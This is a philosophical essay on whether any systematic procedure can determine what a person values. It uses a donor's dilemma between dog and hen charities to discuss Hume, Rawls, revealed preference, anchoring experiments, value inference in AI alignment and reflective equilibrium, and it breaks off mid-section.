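# Whether there is a systematic procedure for determining what to value

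## What a procedure for values would have to do

Many people have changed their minds about what is worth caring about. Metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral and evaluative claims presuppose, asks among other things whether such a change can be an improvement and how anyone could tell. One approach is to look for a procedure, a set of steps that takes a person's attitudes and the facts as input and returns what that person values or should value. No such procedure is generally accepted. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes on decision theory and ethics, began *Outline of Possible Sources of Values* (2013) by admitting "I don't know what my values are", and added that even how to find out was unclear.

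After the admission, Dai lists places to look: gods, other people, a person's actual behaviour, their predicted behaviour in situations that never arose, habits, social roles, explicit reasoning, and intuitions about cases and principles. The longest branch covers questions about the list itself: which sources count, how to combine them when they conflict, and whose judgment decides (the person's today, the person's after long thought, or someone else's). When a reader asked for a precise definition of "values", Dai replied that having one would mean the problem was already solved. The narrower term "final value" is easier to define. It means something a person values for its own sake and not as a means to something else.

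### Mara's money

Mara gives a monthly sum to a shelter for stray dogs. When friends ask why, she says she values reducing suffering. Then she learns that spending the same amount on farmed hens would prevent far more suffering. She believes the figures but finds she does not want to move the money.

We can ask what Mara values now, what she would value if someone corrected her mistakes, and what she ought to value. The answer to the second question depends on what counts as a mistake, and the answer to the third might not appear anywhere in her attitudes, present or corrected. The three answers can differ, since she might care most about dogs now, care most about hens after a month on a poultry farm, and be wrong both times.

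Even the question of what Mara values now is ambiguous. A utility function ranks outcomes numerically by how much an agent prefers them, and in the discussion under the *Outline*, Dai listed eight things a person might mean by "my utility function". Mara ranks dogs highest according to her bank statements, but hens highest according to the principle she states to her friends. Her gut reactions to particular outcomes may give another ranking, and the view she would reach after years of thought may give yet another. Dai's last item was the ranking that represents one's "real values", and Dai was unsure whether there is any fact about these beyond a person's intuitions.

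A commenter pointed out that "source of values" is also ambiguous. It can mean how people discover values, what makes a claim about values true, or what caused people to have values at all. A childhood pet might explain why Mara is fond of dogs, but it wouldn't determine whether she should act on that fondness.

### Means and ends

Part of Mara's trouble looks like a mistake about means, and there is a very old method for choosing means. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle held that we deliberate about means and not about ends. A doctor assumes the end of healing, and an orator the end of persuading. Each then works backwards, rather as a geometer analyses a construction, asking what would bring the end about, and what would bring *that* about, until they reach something they can do now. The search stops if it reaches an impossibility, such as a need for money that nobody can get. If Mara's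 end is "less suffering", this method leads to the hens.

Many interpreters think that Aristotle's "means" include the parts of an end as well as the tools for reaching it. Aristotle did say that people with practical wisdom deliberate well about the good life in general, and friendship, for example, seems to be part of a good life rather than a tool for producing one. On that reading, Mara can also ask whether the "less suffering" she had in mind ever gave hens' suffering full weight. Her answer would partly settle what her end is, though she would still be starting from some end.

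In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that we cannot judge the starting point by reasoning. On his account, reason discovers truth and falsehood, and only something that represents the world can be true or false, so only such a thing can conflict with reason. A passion (his word for a desire or emotion) represents nothing. Anger, for example, is a state a person is in, like thirst. No passion can therefore be contrary to reason. People call a passion unreasonable when it rests on belief in something that does not exist, or when it leads them to choose means that will not work, but in both cases the mistake is in the belief. Hume accepted the consequence that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger.

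On this account, Mara's reluctance may show that relief for dogs is a final value of hers, alongside less suffering. In Hume's example, I want a fruit because I think it delicious, and I stop wanting it once you convince me that it is not. A desire for a mere means should likewise end with the belief that supported it, but Mara still wants to fund the shelter after the news about the hens. The inference is not safe, because Hume was wrong that passions always yield at once when we see our error. Plenty of people stay afraid of flying after reading the accident statistics, and Mara could be keeping her standing order out of habit. Hume also observed that calm desires, including benevolence, produce so little feeling that people mistake them for reason. If that is right, Mara's concern for the hens is also a passion, even though it feels to her like reason opposing sentiment.

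Hume also remarked, in *Moral Distinctions Not Derived from Reason*, a later section of the *Treatise*, that moral writers start with "is" and "is not" and then shift without notice to "ought", never explaining how this new relation could follow from the others. Philosophers still dispute what he meant and whether he was right. On the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics*, factual claims cannot entail an evaluative claim without at least one evaluative premise. For example, inferring from someone's pain that something bad is happening presupposes that pain is bad.

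So the figures about hens, together with every fact about Mara's psychology, do not entail that she ought to move the money. The conclusion follows if we add the premise that one ought to prevent as much suffering as one can, but that premise is itself a value, which the procedure was supposed to supply. Hume's two claims are separable. Someone who thinks that we can recognize directly by reason that cruelty is wrong, and that recognizing this motivates us, rejects his claim that reason sets no ends but can still accept that facts alone do not entail an "ought".

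### Tracking and constitutive procedures

A procedure might find the missing premise or create it. The political philosopher John Rawls (1999) drew this contrast for justice in *A Theory of Justice* and explained it with three examples.

Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedural justice. In perfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard for a fair outcome and a procedure that is sure to meet it. For example, if a fair division of a cake is an equal one, the person who cuts it can be required to take the last piece. Since he wants as much as possible, he will cut equal pieces. In imperfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard but no procedure that is sure to meet it. A criminal trial should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, but even a trial without errors can convict an innocent man, whatever the rules of evidence. In pure procedural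 justice, there is no independent standard, and the outcome is fair because a fair procedure was followed. For example, if players freely enter a series of bets with zero expected gain and nobody cheats, any final distribution of the money is fair.

According to *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, in the cake and trial cases the justice of the outcomes determines whether the procedure is just, whereas in pure procedural justice the procedure makes its outcomes just. Procedures for determining what to value can be divided in the same way. The result of a tracking procedure is right only if it matches something that holds independently of the procedure, while the result of a constitutive procedure is right because the procedure produced it.

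Christine Korsgaard's Tanner Lectures on Human Values, *The Sources of Normativity*, apply the contrast to the question of how to live. Some philosophers think that correct procedures exist because there are independent facts for them to track. This is the natural view for a realist, who holds that what is worth valuing does not depend on anyone's attitudes. Others think there are answers *because* there are correct procedures. Korsgaard illustrates the second view with the tie between means and ends. Nearly everyone agrees that if an act serves my end, I have a reason to do it, and hardly anyone thinks this requires a special kind of entity in the universe. Kant explained that to will an end, rather than just wish for it, is to set out to cause it, and so to take the available means. On this account, the reason comes from a principle about how a will has to operate.

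Plato's *Euthyphro* raised this choice about the gods long before Rawls, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out both sides. If God commands what is right because God knows it to be right, then the standard exists apart from the commands, and the commands do not explain it. If there is no such standard, it is puzzling why the commands have any authority. The same puzzle arises if Mara's own careful reflection takes God's place.

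Suppose she reflects for a year and decides to stay with the dogs. If her reflection was a tracking procedure, she may have done everything well and still be wrong, as the court can be. She is worse off than the court, because new evidence sometimes exposes a wrongful conviction, but it is hard to say what new evidence about a final value would look like. If her reflection was a constitutive procedure, she can go wrong only by reflecting badly.

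Rawls held that someone must actually carry out a pure procedure, which raises a difficulty for this second option. We cannot call a distribution of money fair just because fair bets *could* have led to it, since they could have led to almost any distribution. Many proposals about values appeal to reflection that nobody will ever do, such as what Mara would want if she knew everything relevant. If that reflection could end in many different places, the fact that she could have arrived at a value would justify far too many values. Unlike a card game that people actually play, a constitutive procedure that stays hypothetical needs a single result, or at least a narrow range of them.

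### Four tests

A procedure for values should pass four tests.

1. One can state it without using the values it is meant to find.
2. It gives a definite result.
3. The result can matter to the person.
4. It gives the person a reason to accept the result.

The requirement that a procedure be stated without values is easy to fail, and a procedure that fails it produces the values its author put in. Aristotle asked whether people wish for what is good or for what seems good to them, and answered that the good man judges such things rightly and is, as it were, their "norm and measure". That may well be true, but Mara cannot use it unless she already knows who the good people are, and to know that she may need to know whether good people side with the dogs or the hens.

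The procedure has to give a definite answer because Mara has to send the money somewhere. It is hard to get one without assuming some values along the way, as Greif (2025) argues against the philosopher Sharon Street in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*. On Street's view, a person's reasons are whatever follows from her own judgments and the facts, by rules that are part of what judging is. Greif's example is Joe, who values long-term health and also enjoys smoking. If Joe starts from health, he should quit, but if he starts from smoking, he need not care about a long life. Street's solution is to start from the judgments a person holds most strongly. Greif replies that if Joe starts from the weaker one he is still valuing, only badly, so the rule is not part of what valuing is but an extra assumption about how one ought to value. Greif seems right about this rule, and the difficulty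 looks general. Rules that assume no values tend to leave such conflicts unresolved, and a rule that does resolve them needs its own defence.

The demand that a result can matter goes back to Hume. In *Moral Distinctions Not Derived from Reason*, he argued that those who believe in eternal measures of right and wrong must not only point out the measures but also show how they are connected to the will, since someone can know virtue without conforming their will to it. If a procedure returned something that Mara could never bring herself to care about, it would be odd to call it a value of hers, and it could not guide her. The test requires only that she could come to care, so her indifference to hens today does not rule them out. A committed realist may reject the test on the ground that truths about value need not motivate anyone, so failing it counts against a procedure without refuting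 it.

A procedure can move someone without giving her a reason. Suppose a pill would make Mara care about hens above everything else. The steps are easy to state without mentioning what is good, the result is definite, and it would matter to her enormously, but none of this gives her a reason to take the pill. Korsgaard calls the demand for such a reason the normative question. She pictures someone whom morality requires to die rather than do a certain act, and who asks whether this terrible claim on her is justified. Answering that she really must do it only repeats the claim. Explaining again how the duty follows from some principle doesn't help either, because she is asking why the principle binds her. Korsgaard aims this at realists, but defenders of constitutive procedures need an answer too, since proving to Mara that she followed every step does not tell her why those steps should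 settle what she lives for.

### Six ways things could be

Whether any procedure could pass all four tests depends on what kinds of normative facts exist. Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* (2014) describes six possibilities without choosing among them. They concern what to value, not how beings with different values should cooperate.

1. There are facts about what everyone should value. Most intelligent beings discover them and so come to have similar preferences.
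2. There are such facts, and most intelligent beings have a part of the mind that can discover them and find them motivating, but that part is not fully in charge. Their values end up as compromises, partly shared and partly their own.
3. There are no facts about what everyone should value, but there are facts about how to turn emotions, drives, vague intuitions and circular preferences into proper preferences.
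4. There are no facts of either kind. A person can only think about what to want until she makes up her mind, but for each person this thinking leads to one place.
5. There are no facts of either kind, and the thinking leads to different places depending on trifles, such as whether she drank a cup of coffee first or which argument she met first. There are still facts about rationality, so a being that is already rational can call its preferences its real values.
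6. There are no normative facts at all, including facts about what is rational.

Because of this kind of uncertainty, Dai's *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025) advises designers of AI safety schemes either to avoid depending on contested philosophical ideas or to explain why their scheme would turn out acceptably under each plausible position.

For someone in Mara's situation, the most important difference is between the third and fourth possibilities, which differ on whether there are facts about how to turn drives and emotions into preferences. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She cannot rank the three without reversing at least one of these preferences. If she reverses the last, her ranking is A, B, C. If she reverses the first, it is B, C, A, and if she reverses the middle one, it is C, A, B. All three rankings are consistent. If there are facts about translation,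 one of these repairs could be the correct one for her. If there are none, she will still settle on a repair, but no repair will be the correct one.

Dai argues for such facts on the grounds that it would be strange if there were facts about what is rational but none about how to become rational. The circle suggests that this would not be so strange, because consistency rules it out without determining how to repair it. Similarly, grammar can show that a sentence is faulty without determining what the speaker should have said.

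One reader of *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* could not see how the third possibility differed from the fourth, and Dai answered that facts about translation would make some ways of reflecting wrong. A person might revise her judgments and principles in light of each other until they agree, which is called reflective equilibrium, and still end up with the wrong values for her. Mara starts with an affection for dogs, a sentence about suffering that she sincerely endorses, and a reluctance to touch her standing order, none of which is yet a ranking. If there are facts about how to translate these into a ranking, there is a correct answer to how much the sentence should weigh against the affection, and she can get it wrong. If there are no such facts, whatever she stably settles on is what she values, provided that she would have settled on it by other routes too. If a cup of coffee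 could have changed the outcome, no procedure of reflection gives her a definite result. And if there are no normative facts at all, no procedure can give her a reason to accept its result, and of her three questions only the psychological one, about what she values now, remains.

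## Reading values off choices and stated preferences

Of the three questions about Mara, what she values now looks like one for a psychologist. If having a final value is a state of a person, it ought to show in what she buys, says, notices and regrets. On this view, her values are facts about her, like her eyesight and blood pressure, and we find them by measuring them.

The view has much in its favor. People often gauge each other's values informally, and do it well enough to choose presents and predict quarrels. Psychologists do it formally. Shalom Schwartz, for example, who treats values as beliefs bound up with emotion that guide action, tested his theory with questionnaires in 20 countries. Such measurement doesn't require belief in special evaluative facts, and Hume would have had no objection to studying passions this way. It also does well on most of the tests for a procedure. Its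 steps need not mention what is good, it produces a result, and the result can hardly fail to matter to Mara, since it records what already moves her. If she asks for a further reason to accept the result, a defender can reply that she needs none, just as she needs none to accept her height.

### From choices to a ranking

What Mara says she values doesn't match how she spends her money. Economists have mostly treated spending as the better evidence, because people have to give something up when they make a choice but not when they state a preference. Paul Samuelson developed this approach into a theory in the 1930s and 1940s. To find a person's revealed preferences, we record what she chooses and what she could have chosen instead, and we count the chosen option as preferred to the others.

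Suppose Mara can put her monthly sum into the dog shelter, a hen charity or her own savings, and we know which she would take from each pair and from all three together. Her choices form a ranking if they satisfy a simple version of Samuelson's weak axiom, which says that if she ever takes X when Y is available, she never takes Y when X is available. Say she takes dogs over hens, and hens over savings. Offered all three, she cannot take hens, because dogs are available, and she cannot take savings, because hens are available. So she takes dogs. Since she has now taken dogs when savings were available, she must also take dogs when choosing between just those two, so her preferences cannot run in a circle.

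We can now score each option by how many others it beats, which gives dogs 2, hens 1 and savings 0. These scores are a utility function, because Mara always takes the available option with the highest score. The argument works for any finite list of options, provided we know her choice from every selection of them.

Scores of 900, 5 and 0 would fit Mara's ranking just as well, so the numbers show only the order of her preferences, not their strength. To get more than an order, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern added gambles in the 1940s. Their theorem requires a complete ranking without circles and two further conditions. Continuity requires that if hens rank between dogs and savings, some gamble between dogs and savings is exactly as good to her as hens for certain. Independence requires that mixing the same chance of the same third outcome into two options never changes which one she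 prefers. If Mara meets all the conditions, her choices maximize the average value of a utility function that is fixed except for its zero point and its unit. For example, if dogs score 1, savings score 0, and she is indifferent between hens for certain and an 80 percent chance of dogs with a 20 percent chance of savings, then hens score 0.8.

None of these conditions mentions what is good, but to apply them we have to decide what counts as the same option. In a well-known example from Amartya Sen, a polite guest takes nothing from a bowl with one apple but takes an apple from a bowl with two. He has broken the weak axiom, because he chose nothing when he could have had an apple and then did the opposite, yet his behavior isn't odd. We can make his choices consistent by treating "taking the last apple" as a separate option. But we know to do that only because we know about manners, and if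 we could redescribe options without limit, no pattern of choices would count as inconsistent. We therefore have to decide which differences between options the guest could sensibly care about, which already involves making assumptions about his values.

### Preferences made in the asking

Revealed preference also assumes that people have a preference before anyone measures it. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published an experiment that cast doubt on this. They offered students pairs of gambles with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe gamble gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, while the long shot gave a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. The students first chose between the gambles in each pair and later priced each gamble separately. Of 173 students, 127 put the higher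 price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe gamble. Choosing and pricing are both reasonable ways to reveal a preference, but here they gave opposite rankings. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people choosing look mainly at the odds, while people setting a price start from the prize and adjust too little. The reversals persisted when two sceptical economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, repeated the experiment in 1979 with real money and with controls for the explanations that economists would favour.

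Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), tested whether an arbitrary number could change how much people would pay for a product. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, with an average retail price of about $70. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase. Students whose numbers fell in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet the students still ranked products sensibly, with over 95 percent valuing the keyboard above a trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one.

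In another experiment, Ariely and colleagues asked 132 people how much they would need to be paid to sit through an unpleasant noise they had just heard. People first asked whether they would do it for 50 cents later wanted about 60 cents on average, and those first asked about 10 cents wanted about 40. The two groups' prices did not converge over nine rounds of practice. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices, pick one arbitrarily, and then stay consistent with their earlier choices. Someone who remembered those choices and accepted that preferences should not be circular would never violate that condition, even if they had no preference before the first choice. This possibility is the most serious problem for revealed preference, because consistent choices were supposed to show that a preference existed.

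The distortion may be limited to prices, however. When 90 students went through a version with longer noises and higher payments, those with high social security numbers again demanded more money, $5.76 against $3.55. But when they ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test, the number had no detectable effect. Perhaps they knew how much they disliked the noise but not how to express that in dollars. Mara might likewise have no settled view of what a dog's relief is worth in money and still firmly put dogs before hens. In some cases, though, the problem extends beyond prices. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same three researchers, reports that people sometimes had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

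Others have had trouble reproducing the effect on prices. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis ran the procedure in a laboratory with similar goods (*On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*). Among 79 people setting selling prices, the correlations between the random number and the price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original study. Among 78 people setting buying prices, the correlations were all close to zero. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) disputed a different team's report of a failed replication, arguing in the Data Colada post *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that the team's data agreed with the original.

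*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found that high and low anchors generally push judgments about 0.8 standard deviations apart, a large effect. It found smaller or null effects when the anchor is a random number or when people have incentives to answer well. The keyboard experiment had both features, so a social security number probably does not usually triple what people will pay.

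Plott, who had tried and failed to eliminate preference reversals, later proposed an explanation that keeps stable preferences. His discovered preference hypothesis (1996) is that people have stable preferences but must find out what they are. Their first choices in an unfamiliar setting are impulsive. With practice, feedback and real incentives, their choices become consistent, and eventually they also take other people's rationality into account. On this view, experiments on novices test people before they have discovered their preferences. In *Constructing Stable Preferences* (1999), Hoeffler and Ariely describe a middle position, which they attribute to most researchers, that consumers do construct their preferences while they are new to a kind of choice.

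Everyone in this debate expects experience to make choices steadier. They disagree about whether people who start in different places would settle in the same place, as they should if they are discovering something. In the noise experiments, Ariely and colleagues had groups of six to eight people bid against each other over nine rounds to hear the noise for pay. The bids converged within each group, but groups with different anchors did not converge with each other. Plott could fairly ask for more rounds, but his hypothesis has a worse problem with final values. Someone who overpays for a wine finds out by drinking it, but it isn't clear how Mara could learn from experience that she had been overvaluing dogs.

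### Defending someone else's opinion

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested whether people know their own minds better on moral questions than on keyboards and noises. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some participants rated general principles and others rated current controversies, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime. A slip of paper with the original statements covered part of the first page. When the participant folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of glue and came off. The page then showed two of the statements with their meanings reversed. The ratings were unchanged, so a person who had strongly opposed email monitoring now appeared to support it strongly. The experimenter then asked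 the participant to read out some answers and explain them.

Participants noticed or later reported something wrong in slightly under half of the reversals. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one, and 53 percent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once, according to three raters who did not know which answers had been altered. People noticed more of the reversals when their opinions were strong, but they still missed nearly a third where they had picked 1 or 9. Those who described their moral convictions as strong were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else. Psychologists call this failure to notice "choice blindness", and they first observed it in an experiment where people justified their preference for a photograph of a face they had rejected.

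Hall and colleagues see two interpretations, both unattractive. Either the participants had no real attitudes, which would mean that much of the Swedish public has no views on the main moral controversies of the day, or ordinary rating scales measure nothing. A less drastic interpretation seems possible. Most of the statements set two decent considerations against each other, such as privacy and security, and a person who cares about both can argue sincerely for either side. The trick may have reversed the participants' verdicts without changing what they cared about. If so, a single number from 1 to 9 was a poor record of what they valued, and their later arguments are not much better evidence, since they could have argued for either verdict.

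When elicitation goes well, it is also hard to tell whether it discovered a person's values or helped construct them. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, asked 21 students to explain to a language model what makes an agent's behaviour "respectful" in a simple game about picking apples from orchards. The model proposed features that each student might be relying on and suggested others to consider. Several students revised their definitions as a result. The system then predicted their judgments of new scenes with 68 percent accuracy, adjusted for uneven categories, compared with 59 percent for a version without the reflective dialogue. But the students made those judgments after the dialogue, so the better score suggests that the system captured the definitions they left with and doesn't show whether they held those definitions beforehand.

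### One choice, three sets of values

Now suppose Mara's preferences are perfectly stable and we know what she would do in every possible situation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that we still could not deduce what she values. The paper studies software that infers people's goals from their behaviour, but its argument applies to any observer.

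One model of inferring a person's values from her behaviour has three parts. A *policy*, π, specifies what she does in each situation. A *reward function*, R, assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much she values it. A *planner*, p, turns rewards into actions and includes all her reasoning, habits and biases. Applying the planner to her reward function gives her policy, or p(R) = π. The observer sees only π and has to infer both p and R, but different pairs of p and R can produce the same π, just as different pairs of numbers multiply to 12.

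In the month when Mara has to choose between the dogs and the hens, she chooses the dogs. Three explanations fit her choice.

| | How she chooses | Reward for dogs | Reward for hens | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational Mara | takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | funds the dogs |
| Anti-rational Mara | takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | funds the dogs |
| Indifferent Mara | funds the dogs whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | funds the dogs |

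The same constructions work for a whole lifetime of choices. *Any* reward function fits any behaviour, because we can always pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and outputs what the person does. Watching her for longer would not help, since this holds even if we know everything she would ever do. Someone who wants to act on her behalf has no safe option either, because whatever they do, under some reward function they fall short of the best by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

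The paper's main result is that we can't rule out the anti-rational and indifferent Maras by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Applying the planner to the reward function must reproduce Mara's policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. But each explanation in the table is only the policy with a few lines of code added. For Rational Mara, we write a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. For Indifferent Mara, we write a planner that returns the policy and attach a reward of zero. These explanations are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. If we put a minus sign in front of both the true planner and the true reward function, the signs cancel and the behaviour stays the same.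 The program is barely longer, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than the silly ones. A sensible account of a person has to specify the size of each of her biases, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what she will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine. Her behaviour alone does not determine what counts as a bias, and people's judgments about that vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. An explanation's complexity also depends to some extent on the programming language used to write it. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is one character long, but they would need to know the true explanation first.

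Looking inside Mara's head may not tell us what she values either. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls. She may want the money and think Bob's cards are probably worse. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that he holds the one hand that beats hers. If Alice were a program, we could read the code to see whether it estimates Bob's cards or his mood, provided that the variables mean what their names suggest, but a brain has no named variables to read.

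Still, people do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which they did not learn from observation, about which values are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Engineers often assume that people choose better options more often and make random errors. This rules out Anti-rational Mara, but it goes wrong when people repeat the same error. If Mara keeps her standing order out of habit, each monthly payment is counted as new evidence that she loves dogs. Other possible normative assumptions are that people usually get what they want when the choice is easy, that calm and sincere statements are evidence of values, and that an action someone later calls a slip probably was one.

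Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". That seems slightly off, because Mara's actual reward function, if she has one, is a fact about her mind and not about what she ought to do. But the gap does appear once we rule out the silly explanations. Suppose one Mara cares about suffering wherever it occurs, but her planner gives too much weight to animals she can easily picture. Another Mara cares more about dogs and plans without error. Both explanations are sensible, and in both she funds the shelter. To choose between them, we must decide whether being moved more by a familiar animal is a bias or a value. An assumption strong enough to decide that is no longer a neutral assumption about rationality, since it answers the question Mara was asking.

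### Choosing what to ask

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, rely heavily on preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 79 percent neither defined nor described what they meant by values. These figures are probably higher than for the field as a whole, because Smart and colleagues found the papers by following citations to four influential works on training AI systems that themselves use human preference data. Their readers also did not always agree on how to classify a paper. Even so, the pattern is strong enough to show that the economists' shortcut has become a default in AI alignment.

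Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that a preference ordering contains no reasons. Ranking dogs above hens looks the same whether it comes from love, habit or not wanting to hurt a friend who runs the shelter. They add that nobody can collect preferences without a theory of value, because a researcher could ask about infinitely many comparisons and only a few fit in an interview. For example, to find out whether someone values integrity, we might ask whether they would tell a painful truth or keep a promise under pressure. But we would pick those questions only if we already understood what integrity is.

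Having software choose the questions, by selecting the comparisons whose answers it is least able to predict, reduces this problem but does not remove it. The software needs some description of the options, and its questions will never cover a feature that the description leaves out. If the options in Mara's interview are amounts of money and numbers of animals, the results cannot show that she feels a debt to dogs because people bred them to depend on us.

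Edelman and colleagues favour an alternative they call thick models of value. These restrict the form a value can take, or require some connection with reasons and social practices, while leaving open which values people hold. They compare this to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone says. One project they describe used a language model to interview people about hard cases, such as how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The project recorded what people would pay attention to in choosing a response, rather than a verdict or a slogan like "pro-life". It counted something as a value only if it was a criterion for choosing and not merely a means to something else. In such an interview, Mara might say that she looks for animals that have trusted people and been let down. We would learn more from that than from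 a ranking, and could guess how she would feel about abandoned horses.

Thick models give up some neutrality, because their advocates want to separate values from cravings, fads and social pressure, and someone has to decide where the line falls. Edelman and colleagues accept that they are taking a stance on what values are, and they argue that people who work with preferences take one too, without admitting it. That argument seems right, but it doesn't show that their own line is in the right place. Mara's fondness for dogs could fall on either side of it, as a mere taste or as a form of loyalty.

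### What a perfect reading would leave open

Even if someone solved all of this and built an instrument that measured exactly what Mara values, it would show circular preferences if hers were circular, and a craving for cigarettes if she had one. Welfare economists already face this problem, and some exclude choices that people make under addiction or similar conditions. But as Edelman and colleagues point out, the preferences alone don't determine which conditions to exclude.

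The instrument might also show that Mara cares more about seeming kind to her friends than about any animal. She could accept this as true and still decide that she does not want to be like that. Unlike her height, what she values may change because she disapproves of it. She would then need some way to decide whether to trust the disapproval or the value she disapproves of, but the instrument would only show that she feels both.

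## Bringing judgments and principles into agreement

When Mara disapproves of something she values, she can ask which fits better with everything else she believes, the value or the disapproval. *Reflective equilibrium* is a systematic way to do this. A person collects her judgments, looks for principles that would explain them, and revises one or the other wherever they conflict, until they agree. Knight (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, gives the example of someone who accepts the principle that lying is always wrong but judges that lying to save a life would not be wrong. That person can restrict the principle or change her mind about the case.

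The idea comes from logic, where the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked in 1955 what justifies our rules of inference. He answered that we change a rule if it allows an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. Kauppinen and Hirvelä's *Reflective Equilibrium* (2022) recounts that Goodman admitted this was circular but thought the circle was virtuous, because agreement between rules and inferences is all the justification that either needs. Rawls named the method "reflective equilibrium" in 1971 and used it to test principles of justice against firm convictions, such as the injustice of racial discrimination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Philosophers use it far more often than they mention it, since anyone who tests a principle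 against an example and then adjusts one of them is probably using it.

### What goes in

Rawls started from *considered judgments*, which a person makes when she is informed and calm and has no stake in the answer. He also set aside judgments made with little confidence. Knight objects to this condition. Someone might be certain that the state should protect people from terrorism, but less certain that they have rights to privacy, a public trial and limits on detention without trial. If only the certain judgment counts, her principles will permit almost any breach of civil rights, although most of her judgments oppose this. The objection seems right. Confidence will still matter later, because people more readily give up judgments they hold less confidently.

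In *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, Rechnitzer and Schmidt would drop all of Rawls's entry conditions and let the process deal with suspect judgments. Knight has a good reason for keeping the conditions about circumstances. A sober person who starts with a logical error can find it later, but a drunk person can't reason away the effects of being drunk.

Kauppinen and Hirvelä illustrate the next steps with an imaginary inquirer, Oona, who wants to know what makes a distribution of wealth just. She sets aside her belief that the American economy is unjust, because she suspects she merely envies the very rich. She still thinks hard work deserves a reward, that we should respect people's economic choices, and that taxes should give everyone a good life. A principle of maximizing total well-being explains her view of taxes but conflicts with the other two judgments. A principle closer to Rawls's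 gives everyone fair access to social advantages and lets people keep what they earn under rules that most benefit the worst-off. It fits her views on work and choice better, but it does not guarantee a good life to people who choose badly. Oona adopts this principle and scales back her view of taxes, now holding that they should pay for education and health care.

Oona would have reached a *narrow* equilibrium if she had only matched principles to her existing judgments, with minor corrections. A *wide* equilibrium also has to fit the arguments for rival principles and her background theories about people and the world. For instance, Oona believes that determinism is true and therefore nobody is responsible for anything, which counts against rewarding hard work. But she also believes that metaphysics is beyond human reason, so she trusts her ethics more. She compromises by saying that hard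 work *entitles* people to a reward, whether or not they deserve it.

Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version in 1979, thought that background theories could support a principle independently of how well it matches judgments about cases. Rawls, for example, held that people are fundamentally separate, so a benefit to one person does not make up for a harm to another. Derek Parfit thought the separation was less deep, which makes it easier to accept principles that trade one person's loss for another's gain. Daniels required the background theory to have support beyond the judgments that the principle already explains, because otherwise those judgments would be counted twice.

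Defenders of the method also differ over how far a person may move from her starting point. A conservative version keeps a presumption in favour of her initial judgments. Catherine Elgin defends this presumption on the ground that a person can make her beliefs coherent just by ignoring whatever does not fit. Michael DePaul set out a radical version, which gives initial judgments no priority over later ones. On this version, a person might read Marx or Nietzsche, undergo a conversion, and reject most of what she used to believe. Rawls called even our firmest convictions "provisional fixed points". Most defenders now agree that later judgments can override earlier ones, but they disagree about whether the earlier ones deserve any extra weight.

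### A score for coherence

None of this specifies how closely judgments and principles must fit, or which to revise when they don't. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, answer both questions with a model that a computer can run. The model starts with a *sentence pool*, which contains every sentence relevant to a topic and its negation, and a fixed list of which sentences imply which. A person's *commitments*, C, are the sentences she accepts. They cannot include both a sentence and its negation, but they may conflict in ways that only become clear through argument. Her *theory*, T, is a consistent set of sentences that serve as her principles and imply other sentences.

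The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three measures.

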